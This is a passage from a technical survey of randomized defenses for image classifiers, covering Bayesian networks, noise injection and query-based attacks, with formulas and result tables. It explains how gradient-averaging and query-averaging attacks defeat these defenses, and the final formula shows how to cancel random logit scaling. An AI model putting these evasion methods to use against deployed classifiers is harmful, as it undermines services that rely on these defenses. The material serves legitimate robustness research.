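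The experiments ran an NVIDIA RTX 3090 at 0.806 or 0.837 volts instead of 1.031, the lowest values at which training finished reliably, without changing the clock speed. Power fell by 38.8% and 33.9% respectively, close to what one would expect if power is proportional to the square of the voltage. Multiplying two tensors a billion times and comparing the bits with the correct results showed that nearly all errors were in the mantissa, which holds a floating-point number's digits, and few were in the exponent, which sets its scale. A trained network predicted almost as well at the low voltage as at the normal one, so undervolting this GPU at prediction time would add very little randomness.

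Because the finished network is deterministic, an attacker can compute exact gradients in a single pass. Omidi and colleagues attacked three small networks, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, with 100-step PGD. In their plots, the undervolted networks are more accurate than their counterparts at every perturbation budget where either has nonzero accuracy. The gain also appears in adversarially trained networks, and it is smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three.

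This evaluation avoids the main problem of noise defenses, but the result is preliminary. Tiny arithmetic differences lead to different weights even when two training runs start from the same random seed, and robust accuracy can vary between runs. Several runs at each voltage would be needed to separate the effect of the faults from this variation. The result also lacks a plausible mechanism, since the errors mostly affect digits that rarely matter.

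### The designs compared

The last column of the table gives accuracy under attack minus that of the same architecture without noise. The attack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for the transformer, which is attacked at 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Design | Where the noise enters | Adversarial training | Attack steps × draws | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn2Perturb | Output of each block | Yes | 7 × 80 | +7.2 or +9.4 |
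| Weight-covariance alignment | Last hidden layer | No | 10 × 50 | +67.5 (+43.0 under Square Attack) |
| Defensive tensorization, $\theta = 0.8$ | Core of the factorized weights | No | 10 × 1 | +42.9 |
| Defensive tensorization, best model | Core of the factorized weights | Yes | 500 × 20 | +10.9 |
| Random channel factors | Transformer channels | Yes | 10 × 5 | −2.3 to +0.2 |
| Undervolted training | Arithmetic during training only | With and without | 100 × 1 | Positive, but only in plots |

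The two largest margins come from defenses without adversarial training, whose baselines have almost no accuracy under attack. Adversarial training alone would add about 44 points to such a baseline.

Learn2Perturb and defensive tensorization were compared with older forms of adversarial training. In 2021, Eustratiadis and colleagues listed noise-free ResNet-18 networks with 55.5% and 56.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. The higher figure is for TRADES, which penalizes a network for changing its prediction between an image and its adversarial version. Learn2Perturb's 53.3% and tensorization's 54.9% after averaging are both lower. The attacks differ, and a longer one would reduce the TRADES figure, but some of the margin in the table probably reflects an outdated baseline. A direct test would attack a TRADES network with and without the added noise, using the same number of steps.

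## Bayesian networks with random weights

Learn2Perturb needs an extra term in its loss to stop training from removing the noise. Bayesian neural networks get a similar term from probability theory, because they learn a distribution for every weight instead of a single value. One such network, Adv-BNN, reportedly beat adversarial training alone by up to 17.8 points. Roland Zimmermann re-tested it on one dataset, and the lead disappeared when he used averaged gradients and a better-tuned baseline. According to a separate theory, Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks without adversarial training because their averaged gradient is zero in an idealized limit. Attacks published in 2024 broke the networks used as evidence for this theory. The mathematical result still holds, but it applies to far fewer cases than had been assumed.

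### A distribution for every weight

Ordinary training looks for one set of weights $w$ that fits the training data $D$. Many other sets would fit about as well, and a Bayesian network keeps all of them, weighted by how plausible they are. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a broad distribution chosen before training, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

Here $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the correct labels, and $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior. To classify a picture, the network draws several sets of weights from the posterior, computes the class probabilities with each set and averages them. This is averaged prediction in which each noise draw is an entire set of weights.

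Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a deep network's weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving over a surface that is lower where the weights are more plausible, and records its position at intervals. Given enough time, the recorded positions follow the true posterior, but the method is extremely slow for large networks. Variational inference is much faster. It fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, which ignores correlations between weights. Dropout at prediction time is a cruder variational approximation.

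### Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined variational inference with adversarial training. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the random self-ensemble. Adv-BNN stores a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j = e^{s_j}$ for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and draws

$$w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\eta_j, \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Since the random number $\eta_j$ does not depend on the parameters, backpropagation can adjust both the mean and the spread. Training minimizes

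$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_w\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta, w)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_j\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_j}+\frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12\right].$$

The first term is adversarial training, with the loss averaged over the random weights. The second measures how far each weight's distribution has moved from the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and spread $\sigma_0$. Its logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma_j$ approaches zero, so it penalizes removing the noise. With $\sigma_0 = 0.05$, as for CIFAR-10, the penalty for a weight with mean zero is 0 at a spread of 0.05, 1.8 at 0.005 and 4.1 at 0.0005. The factor $\alpha$ can weaken this penalty. Liu and colleagues set it to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to 1/50 for their other two datasets.

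The Adv-BNN paper compares its method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (larger photographs, with only 5,000 training images) and on ImageNet-143, a 143-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives Adv-BNN's accuracy under PGD at each perturbation budget, with its lead over adversarial training in brackets.

| Dataset | Clean | Smallest budget | Second budget | Third budget | Largest budget |
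|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.7% (−0.6) | 0.015: 68.7% (+10.4) | 0.035: 45.4% (+14.3) | 0.055: 26.9% (+11.4) | 0.07: 18.6% (+8.3) |
| STL-10 | 59.9% (−3.3) | 0.015: 51.8% (+5.1) | 0.035: 37.6% (+10.2) | 0.055: 27.2% (+14.4) | 0.07: 21.1% (+14.1) |
| ImageNet-143 | 47.3% (−1.4) | 0.004: 43.8% (+6.2) | 0.01: 39.3% (+16.3) | 0.016: 30.2% (+17.8) | 0.02: 24.6% (+17.1) |

A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one. Averaging over 10 to 20 passes was enough for stable predictions.

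The explanation for the gain involves smoothness. To first order, adversarial training penalizes the size of the loss gradient at the training images, but the gradient stays large on test images. Liu and colleagues hoped that random weights would help the smoothness carry over to test images, though their experiments do not measure this directly.

Their attack drew new weights and computed one gradient at each of its 20 steps. They argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and found that accuracy barely changed when they increased the number of steps to 1,000. But as with parametric noise injection, a plateau under PGD with one draw per step does not show that the noise has averaged out. Using more draws per step could have exposed the problem.

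### Zimmermann's averaged attack

Zimmermann ran that test in *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019). He used the released STL-10 models, averaged predictions over 40 passes, and reproduced the published accuracies exactly at budgets of 0.035 and 0.07. He then replaced the single-draw gradient at each attack step with an average over several weight draws. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, beyond which more steps did not help. He also tuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network, making it more robust than the published baseline. Finally, he trained a new Adv-BNN on adversarial examples from the averaged attack.

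| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The first network has no noise, so averaging doesn't affect it. Averaging lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by 7.3 points at the smaller budget and 12.5 at the larger one. Adv-BNN would still have led the published baseline (27.4% and 7.0%) by 2.9 and 1.6 points, but it trailed the retuned baseline by 0.3 and 2.2 points.

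Retuning lowered the baseline's clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%, which complicates the comparison. At a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN is about as robust as the retuned network and six points more accurate on unaltered images. On a straight line between the two baselines, an ordinary network with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy would score about 28.5% and 8.4% under attack, 1.8 and 0.3 points below Adv-BNN. This rough estimate suggests that the original Adv-BNN offered at most a slightly better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than adversarial training, not the 10 to 14 point advantage first reported.

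The Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack was the most robust of the three. Against averaged gradients, it beat the retuned baseline by 0.6 points at 0.035 and by 2.6 points at 0.07, though its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower. With 8,000 test images, the 0.6-point gain could be due to chance, but the 2.6-point gain is too large to come from the choice of test images alone. It could still come from the choice of training settings, and Zimmermann says that the advantage may not be significant.

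The change from the second row to the third fits the pattern of parametric noise injection, where noise seems to have weakened the adversarial examples used in training. Averaging during training strengthened them but required more computation. Clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points, and accuracy under the averaged attack rose by 0.9 and 4.8 points.

Zimmermann does not state how many draws he averaged per step, so a larger number might lower the accuracies in both Bayesian rows further. He also left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so his comment does not test the largest margins. The same attack would probably have reduced those too, since the margins on all three datasets were measured with one draw per step.

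### Why the average gradient might vanish

Zimmermann's result assumes that averaging gives the attacker a better direction. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that for a true Bayesian network, averaging should eventually give no direction.

Their starting point is that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, a lower-dimensional surface called the data manifold. Take images with two pixel values, and suppose the second is zero in every image that ever occurs. The class depends on the sign of the first. A network whose score for the positive class is

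$$f(x) = x_1 + a\,x_2$$

classifies every real image correctly whatever the value of $a$. If $a = 100$, an attacker can take the image $(1, 0)$, change the second value by $-0.03$ and bring the score from 1 to −2. If $a = -100$, the same change raises the score to 4. Training data cannot distinguish the two networks, so the posterior gives them equal weight, and the average score, $x_1$, does not depend on the second value.

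The general argument has three steps.

1. With unlimited data and a sufficiently large, fully trained network, the loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold. Its gradient can therefore have no component along the manifold, only at right angles to it.
2. For every network with a given right-angled gradient, there is another that agrees with it on the manifold and has the opposite gradient.
3. If the prior is uninformative, the two networks have equal weight in the posterior, so the expected gradient is zero.

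Each sampled network may be easy to fool, but the gradient averaged over all of them gives an attacker no direction to follow. An averaged-gradient attack would then fail because it estimates that average accurately, and drawing more networks would make the attack less effective.

The theorem requires infinite data, an overparameterized network at full convergence, a smooth data manifold, an uninformative prior and samples from the true posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that this limit never occurs in practice and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it, but they still expected considerable protection for accurate, expressive networks.

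The third step also does not follow from the second alone, because the existence of an opposite network does not guarantee that the posterior gives as much weight to networks like it as to networks like the original. The same team made this point in the extended version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), which describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves it under a stronger assumption. The proof requires the data to lie on a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin, and the network to be infinitely wide.

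An infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a model whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, $\sum_i c_i K(x, x_i)$. In the simplest case the similarity depends only on the dot product $x \cdot x_i$. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to the subspace, then $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training image, and

$$(x + t v)\cdot x_i = x \cdot x_i .$$

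Moving the image along $v$ leaves every similarity unchanged, so the average prediction stays the same. In real network architectures, the similarity also depends on the length of $x$, but this length changes only with the square of $t$, so the gradient along $v$ is still zero. The proof holds for training sets of any size.

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the effect on points along a line in the plane. In networks with 512 hidden neurons, the average gradient at right angles to the line was 0.013 in a Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.123 in an ordinary network. With 16 neurons, the averages were 0.056 and 0.434.

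### Evidence from MNIST-scale networks

To test whether the theorem applies to real networks, Carbone and colleagues trained fully connected Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and the one trained with variational inference had three layers of 512. The average gradient shrank toward zero as they drew more weight samples, and settled after about 100 samples.

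The shrinking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average of many partly conflicting gradients is shorter than a single one in any random network, including those that an averaged-gradient attack breaks. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny average gradient can still guide them. For this reason, Carbone and colleagues ran both attacks on 500 images, with gradients averaged over 250 weight samples and a budget of 0.1. For comparison, they also moved every pixel by the full budget in a random direction.

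| Dataset and sampling method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. It is also a standard symptom of obfuscated gradients. In the first row, random noise reduced a network with about 95% clean accuracy to 85%, so there are images within the budget that the network misclassifies and that PGD failed to find.

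The extended paper reports much lower accuracy for a smaller network with one hidden layer. On MNIST at the same budget of 0.1, with 50 weight samples, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. This ranking supports the theory, since networks with more faithful posteriors were more robust.

Bortolussi and colleagues also found the gradient-free attack ZOO much less effective against Bayesian networks. However, this is not an independent check, because small changes to the input give ZOO no useful information if the averaged output is flat around an image or rounding makes it appear flat.

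### Errors in the attacks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the public code behind four papers that claimed Bayesian networks were robust, including both papers on vanishing gradients. They found mistakes in all four, and each mistake made the attack weaker or the defense look better.

- **A second softmax.** Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network already outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, a network that is certain of its answer then appears to give it 23%, and each other class 8.5%. The loss can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, and the attack gets a distorted signal. All four papers had this error.
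- **Gradients that round to zero.** The networks in the vanishing-gradient papers produced such large logits that the gradient rounded to exactly zero for a large share of the images, which may also have happened with weight-covariance alignment. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate losses, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction.
- **An attack on the wrong network.** In tests of a regularizer that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, the attack computed its gradient on one randomly chosen network. It also used a step size of at least 10,000, which throws every pixel to the edge of its permitted range at each step.
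- **Clues that gave the adversarial images away.** Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal had reported in 2018 that dropout uncertainty can flag adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Their code left batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, in training mode. Because clean, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, those statistics could reveal which group an image came from. The code also clipped noisy images with values up to 255 to the range from 0 to 1, which destroyed most of their content.

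To fix the rounding problem, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while generating the adversarial images, then tested the images on the original network. With two classes, a logit lead of 50 gives a probability that rounds to 1, but dividing it by 100 leaves a lead of 0.5, which gives a probability of 62% and a usable gradient. After these corrections, 40 steps of PGD left 2.19% accuracy on MNIST for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% for variational inference. The 2020 paper had reported 97.0% and 93.8%, respectively.

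The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, and the original test used 0.1. An attacker with three times the budget would do better even without any error in the code. Feng and colleagues also tested their own networks at budgets from very small values up to the standard one, and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at any of them. That is better evidence against the 2020 claim than the drop from 97% to 2%. A corrected attack on the original networks at 0.1 would show how much of the drop came from the errors.

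The other corrections changed the numbers less but still left the claims without support. Under PGD at a budget of 0.16, accuracy with the 2021 regularizer fell from 11.38% to 4.22%. The detector for cats and dogs did no better than chance.

### New attacks on Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, variational inference on the weights, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used small convolutional networks for the first two datasets and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They attacked with 40 steps of PGD, using 10 weight samples per step, and predicted with 100 weight samples. The table gives accuracy under PGD at standard budgets.

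| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57% | 6.73% | not run |
| Dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference on the weights | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

Clean accuracy was above 99% on MNIST and above 92% on the other two datasets. The Bayesian networks did slightly worse than the ordinary one on the first two datasets and no better on the third. The few percent accuracy that remains under attack is probably due to a limit of the attack, which Feng and colleagues did not tune to reach zero.

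Results under the single-step FGSM attack vary much more between methods. On MNIST, accuracy was 41.94% for the function-space method and 2.60% for variational inference on the weights. A study that relied on FGSM could therefore have found a large advantage for one Bayesian method over another.

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result matters most for the theorem, because this method comes closest to the true posterior. The network had only about 100,000 weights, so the result is weak evidence about large networks. It is also unclear how well the samples covered the posterior. In the appendix, a run on 10,000 MNIST images discarded 100 samples and kept 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. Such short moves probably leave successive samples close together, so networks with opposite gradients might never appear in the same average. The appendix reports about 96% accuracy for this setup,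 but the main results list 99.26%, so the published table may come from a longer run.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty can be used to detect adversarial images. Half of the test images were adversarial, and the network could refuse the images for which its uncertainty was highest. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all refusal rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random refusal 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Their strongest attack uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the network's uncertainty.

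On CIFAR-10, the three methods tested scored about 20%, so the networks were rejecting mostly clean images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, scoring 60.2% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST score is above chance, so it does not fit the paper's general claim that every method failed. A more faithful posterior seems to improve detection somewhat on the easiest dataset, but not enough to make it reliable.

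### What the theorem protects

Feng and colleagues write that the theorem correctly describes the infinite limit but does not seem to explain what happens in real networks. The gap between the limit and real networks has several causes, some of which would remain even with perfect sampling.

The first concerns which gradient vanishes. A loss that cannot fall below zero has zero gradient wherever it equals zero. In the limit of perfect training, the loss gradient therefore vanishes at real images even for a single ordinary network, yet ordinary networks are easy to fool. An attacker can follow the gradient of the logits instead, or rescale the logits as Feng and colleagues did. The 2022 claim about the network's average output is the substantive one.

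That statement covers only directions at right angles to the subspace that the training images span. Some corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so the proof covers changes to those pixels for an infinitely wide Bayesian network. The 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions, which would leave no direction protected. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when the data lie on a curved surface, because distant training images have little influence on a prediction, but they have not proved it.

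A zero gradient also applies only very close to the image. Suppose the correct class leads by $1 - 2{,}000\,t^2$ at a distance $t$ from the image. The gradient at $t = 0$ is zero, but a move of 0.03 brings the lead to −0.8 and changes the label. PGD with a random start would find this example easily, because the gradient is nonzero everywhere except at the original image. Vanishing gradients are one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described, and proving that gradients vanish does not prove that there are no adversarial examples. Both papers on the theorem limit their guarantee to gradient-based attacks.

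The theorem does not cover Adv-BNN. Feng and colleagues point out that when adversarial images replace the original training images, the learned distribution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. They also cite a 2022 finding by Bao Gia Doan and colleagues that this kind of adversarial training may collapse the distribution onto nearly identical networks, which would leave little randomness to average over. Any robustness that Adv-BNN keeps under averaged gradients must therefore come from its adversarial training and the smoothing added by its random weights, and on STL-10 the smoothing added at most a few points.

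## Feature noise against attackers who can only query the model

The corrected attacks on Bayesian networks compute gradients, which requires the network's weights. Someone who uses a classifier through an online service usually sees only its outputs. Noise is a bigger obstacle for this attacker, because every reading of the output is noisy and uses up a query. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023; ICLR 2024) describes a defense that adds noise to the hidden layers of an already trained network. On CIFAR-10, it raised one network's accuracy under a 10,000-query attack from 0.1% to 58.4%. When the attacker averaged ten replies per reading, accuracy fell to 23.1% for the same number of queries.

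### Attacking through outputs alone

Score-based attacks need the class scores. The attacker tries to lower the correct class's lead, its score minus the highest other score, which turns negative once the network errs. Write $D(x)$ for this lead. One approach estimates the gradient from output differences. The attacker adds a small random probe $\sigma_a u$ to the image, with $u$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and computes

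$$\hat g = \frac{D(x+\sigma_a u) - D(x)}{\sigma_a}\,u.$$

An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the slope of the loss in one direction from a pair of queries. Averaging these estimates over many probes approximates the gradient, which the attacker then uses to take PGD steps. NES (natural evolution strategies) works this way, typically with 30 to 60 probes per step. A white-box attacker can get the slope for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image from a single backward pass.

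The other approach is random search, in which the attacker proposes a change and keeps it only if the correct class's lead shrinks. Square Attack works this way, as does SignHunter, which flips the sign of the changes to blocks of pixels. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 image, using an average of only 115 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 pixel levels.

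Decision-based attacks see only the predicted label. They search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, and usually need more queries.

### What noise does to a probe

Suppose a probe changes the output by 0.001 and the network's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.014, and its sign is right only 53% of the time. Averaging each reading over 200 queries reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.001, the same as the change being measured. The sign is then right 84% of the time, but each comparison takes 400 queries, so an attacker limited to 10,000 queries can make only 25.

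An attacker can use fewer queries by making the probe larger. If the output changes in proportion to the probe, a probe ten times as large changes it by 0.01, and two queries per reading are enough to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. But the output soon stops changing in proportion as the probe grows, so large probes give a poor estimate of the local slope.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed this contest for Gaussian noise on the input image. Their bound on the number of queries for a gradient-estimating attack grows with

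$$\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\sigma_a} + \frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the defender's noise. Compared with no noise, the bound is 5.8 times as high when the defender's noise equals the probe and 229 times as high when it is ten times as large. These are upper bounds, so the actual cost may rise less.

The ratio also explains why small noise can seem more effective than it is. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even small input noise can neutralize most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues found that the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the noise and probe sizes were both 0.01, and wrote that earlier work had overestimated small noise because it ignored the attacker's choice of probe size.

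In their tests, Qin and colleagues therefore tuned the probe size and averaged up to 10 model outputs per reading. With noise of 0.02 on a wide ResNet, Square Attack failed on 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 2% without noise, while clean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6%. On ImageNet, the attack's failure rate rose from 0% to 10.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Adversarial training alone gave higher failure rates, 49.9% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on ImageNet, but lower clean accuracy. Adding noise of 0.05 to the adversarially trained networks raised these failure rates to 73.0% and 38.6%. Parametric noise injection reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10.

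### Moving the noise into the hidden layers

Nguyen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the output $h(x)$ of one or more hidden layers, with fresh noise for every query and no retraining. Their analysis asks how often noise makes a random search take the wrong decision. For small changes, the network is nearly linear. The probe then moves the lead by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_a\|\nabla_x D\|$, and the noise in two readings adds an error with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma_d\|\nabla_h D\|$. The probability that the error reverses the sign is

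$$P(\text{wrong decision}) = \frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_d\,\|\nabla_h D\|}{\sigma_a\,\|\nabla_x D\|}\right).$$

For noise on the input, the two gradients are the same and cancel. The attacker then decides wrongly 4.5% of the time if the noise is a tenth the size of the probe, 30% if they are the same size, and 48% if the noise is ten times as large. The probability can't exceed 50%, so beyond some point more noise mostly lowers clean accuracy.

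When noise is added to a hidden layer, its effect on the attack also depends on the ratio of the gradients. This ratio is large where the lead is sensitive to the layer's features, but there the same noise also disturbs ordinary predictions more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compare layers at equal clean accuracy. Noise flips a correct prediction when the lead is small relative to $\|\nabla_h D\|$, so the best layer has its steep gradients on images with a large lead. In VGG-19, the deeper layers had this property. The ratio of the gradients also rose after one step toward an adversarial example, which suggests that the noise becomes more disruptive as the attack proceeds.

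The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images after the attack, with noise that lowers clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. In cells with two figures, the first is for a limit of 1,000 queries and the second for 10,000.

| Dataset and network | Noise | Clean | Square, 10,000 queries | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | None | 97.66% | 0.1% | 71.7% / 21.7% | 3.7% / 0.2% |
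| | Input | 95.98% | 48.8% | 93.1% / 85.4% | 26.8% / 26.0% |
| | Hidden | 95.95% | 52.8% | 93.2% / 86.2% | 32.5% / 30.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | None | 96.28% | 0.1% | 68.8% / 16.6% | 3.2% / 0.3% |
| | Input | 94.92% | 27.1% | 89.5% / 58.0% | 22.7% / 21.8% |
| | Hidden | 94.93% | 58.4% | 92.2% / 77.9% | 43.2% / 42.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None | 80.37% | 0.2% | 36.2% / 4.3% | 6.6% / 0.4% |
| | Input | 78.46% | 39.8% | 69.4% / 41.5% | 49.3% / 47.2% |
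| | Hidden | 78.43% | 41.5% | 65.6% / 40.6% | 51.3% / 49.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | None | 74.21% | 0.0% | 19.6% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% |
| | Input | 71.43% | 17.8% | 47.4% / 11.5% | 28.3% / 27.1% |
| | Hidden | 71.21% | 22.2% | 55.1% / 28.4% | 36.5% / 32.8% |

Input noise and hidden noise both make these attacks much less successful. Without noise, Square Attack succeeded on nearly every image. With hidden noise, it succeeded on about 38% of correctly classified images for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and about 47% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Hidden noise does much better than input noise only on VGG-19. On the ResNets and two vision transformers, their results usually differ by a few points in either direction, and with 1,000 images, much of that difference could be chance.

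The protection also shrinks quickly as the perturbation budget grows. Under SignHunter, the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 with hidden noise kept 43.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.05, 19.7% at 0.075 and 7.9% at 0.1. Like input noise, hidden noise works better when combined with adversarial training. Against Square Attack limited to 1,000 queries, a ResNet-20 had 32.5% accuracy with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with hidden noise alone and 77.8% with both.

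Noise also disrupts decision-based attacks, because it makes the label unreliable near the boundary. Under the decision-based SignFlip attack, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept 82.5% accuracy with hidden noise, 85.5% with input noise and 20.5% without either.

### Averaging the replies

An attacker who suspects that a model adds noise can send each image several times and average the scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-19 under Square Attack.

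| Replies averaged per reading | Total queries | Input noise | Hidden noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 10.5% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 30.2% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.2% | 23.1% |

Against hidden noise, attacks that averaged repeated readings did more damage with 1,000 queries than attacks that used single readings did with 10,000. The first row therefore overstates how well the defense works against an attacker who knows about it. Hidden noise still holds up better than input noise, which gives almost no protection after 10,000 averaged queries.

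Averaging ten replies to each probe did not help NES. Against the same VGG-19 with hidden noise, 10,000 queries left 77.9% accuracy without averaging and 86.0% with it. Random search decides on each proposal separately, and a wrong decision can spoil the steps that follow. NES estimates a gradient, which already averages over many probes, so sending the same probe ten times removes no more noise than sending ten different probes, and explores fewer directions.

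Qin and colleagues saw the same contrast with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten replies cut Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%, but NES's only from 48.4% to 44.3%. On ImageNet, NES failed slightly more often with averaging. When they allowed ten times as many queries, NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 34.2%, and successful attacks took 5,763 queries on average instead of 1,448.

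They also argue that averaging has a limited effect in theory, because their bound contains a term that does not vanish however many replies the attacker averages. But this is an upper bound, so it cannot show that an attack must fail. With unlimited replies, the attacker can recover the network's average output. That average is a fixed function and, under their assumption, at least as smooth as the original network, so the bound for a noise-free network applies to it.

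### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues avoid losing clean accuracy by applying the noise after the network's decision. Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by one random number $m$, drawn anew for each query from a uniform distribution, for example between 0.5 and 10. Because $m$ is positive, the top class stays the same, but the reported confidence changes. If there are two classes and the first has a logit 2 higher than the second, its probability is 88% without scaling, but the service reports 73% for $m = 0.5$ and almost 100% for $m = 10$.

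They compared this with input noise, hidden noise and logit noise on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The last column gives the highest success rate across three settings, which use 25, 50 or 100 replies per reading.

| Defense | Clean accuracy lost | SignHunter | Square, 1 reply | Square, 10 replies | Square, 25 to 100 replies |
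|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 points | 73.7% | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 points | 43.1% | 56.5% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Hidden noise | 0.64 points | 45.1% | 58.9% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 18.8% | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 17.9% | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% |

Logit scaling performs best in every column, and successful attacks with 100 replies per reading needed about 2,000 queries on average. But scaling factors from 0.5 to 10 raised the network's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, from 2.7% to 4.0%.

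The ranking probably depends on the attacker using plain averages. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and one factor multiplies them all. An attacker can therefore divide the lead by the standard deviation of the logits:

$$\frac{m z_y - \max_{i\ne y} m z_i}{\mathrm{std}(m z)} = \frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{\mathrm{std}(z)}.$$

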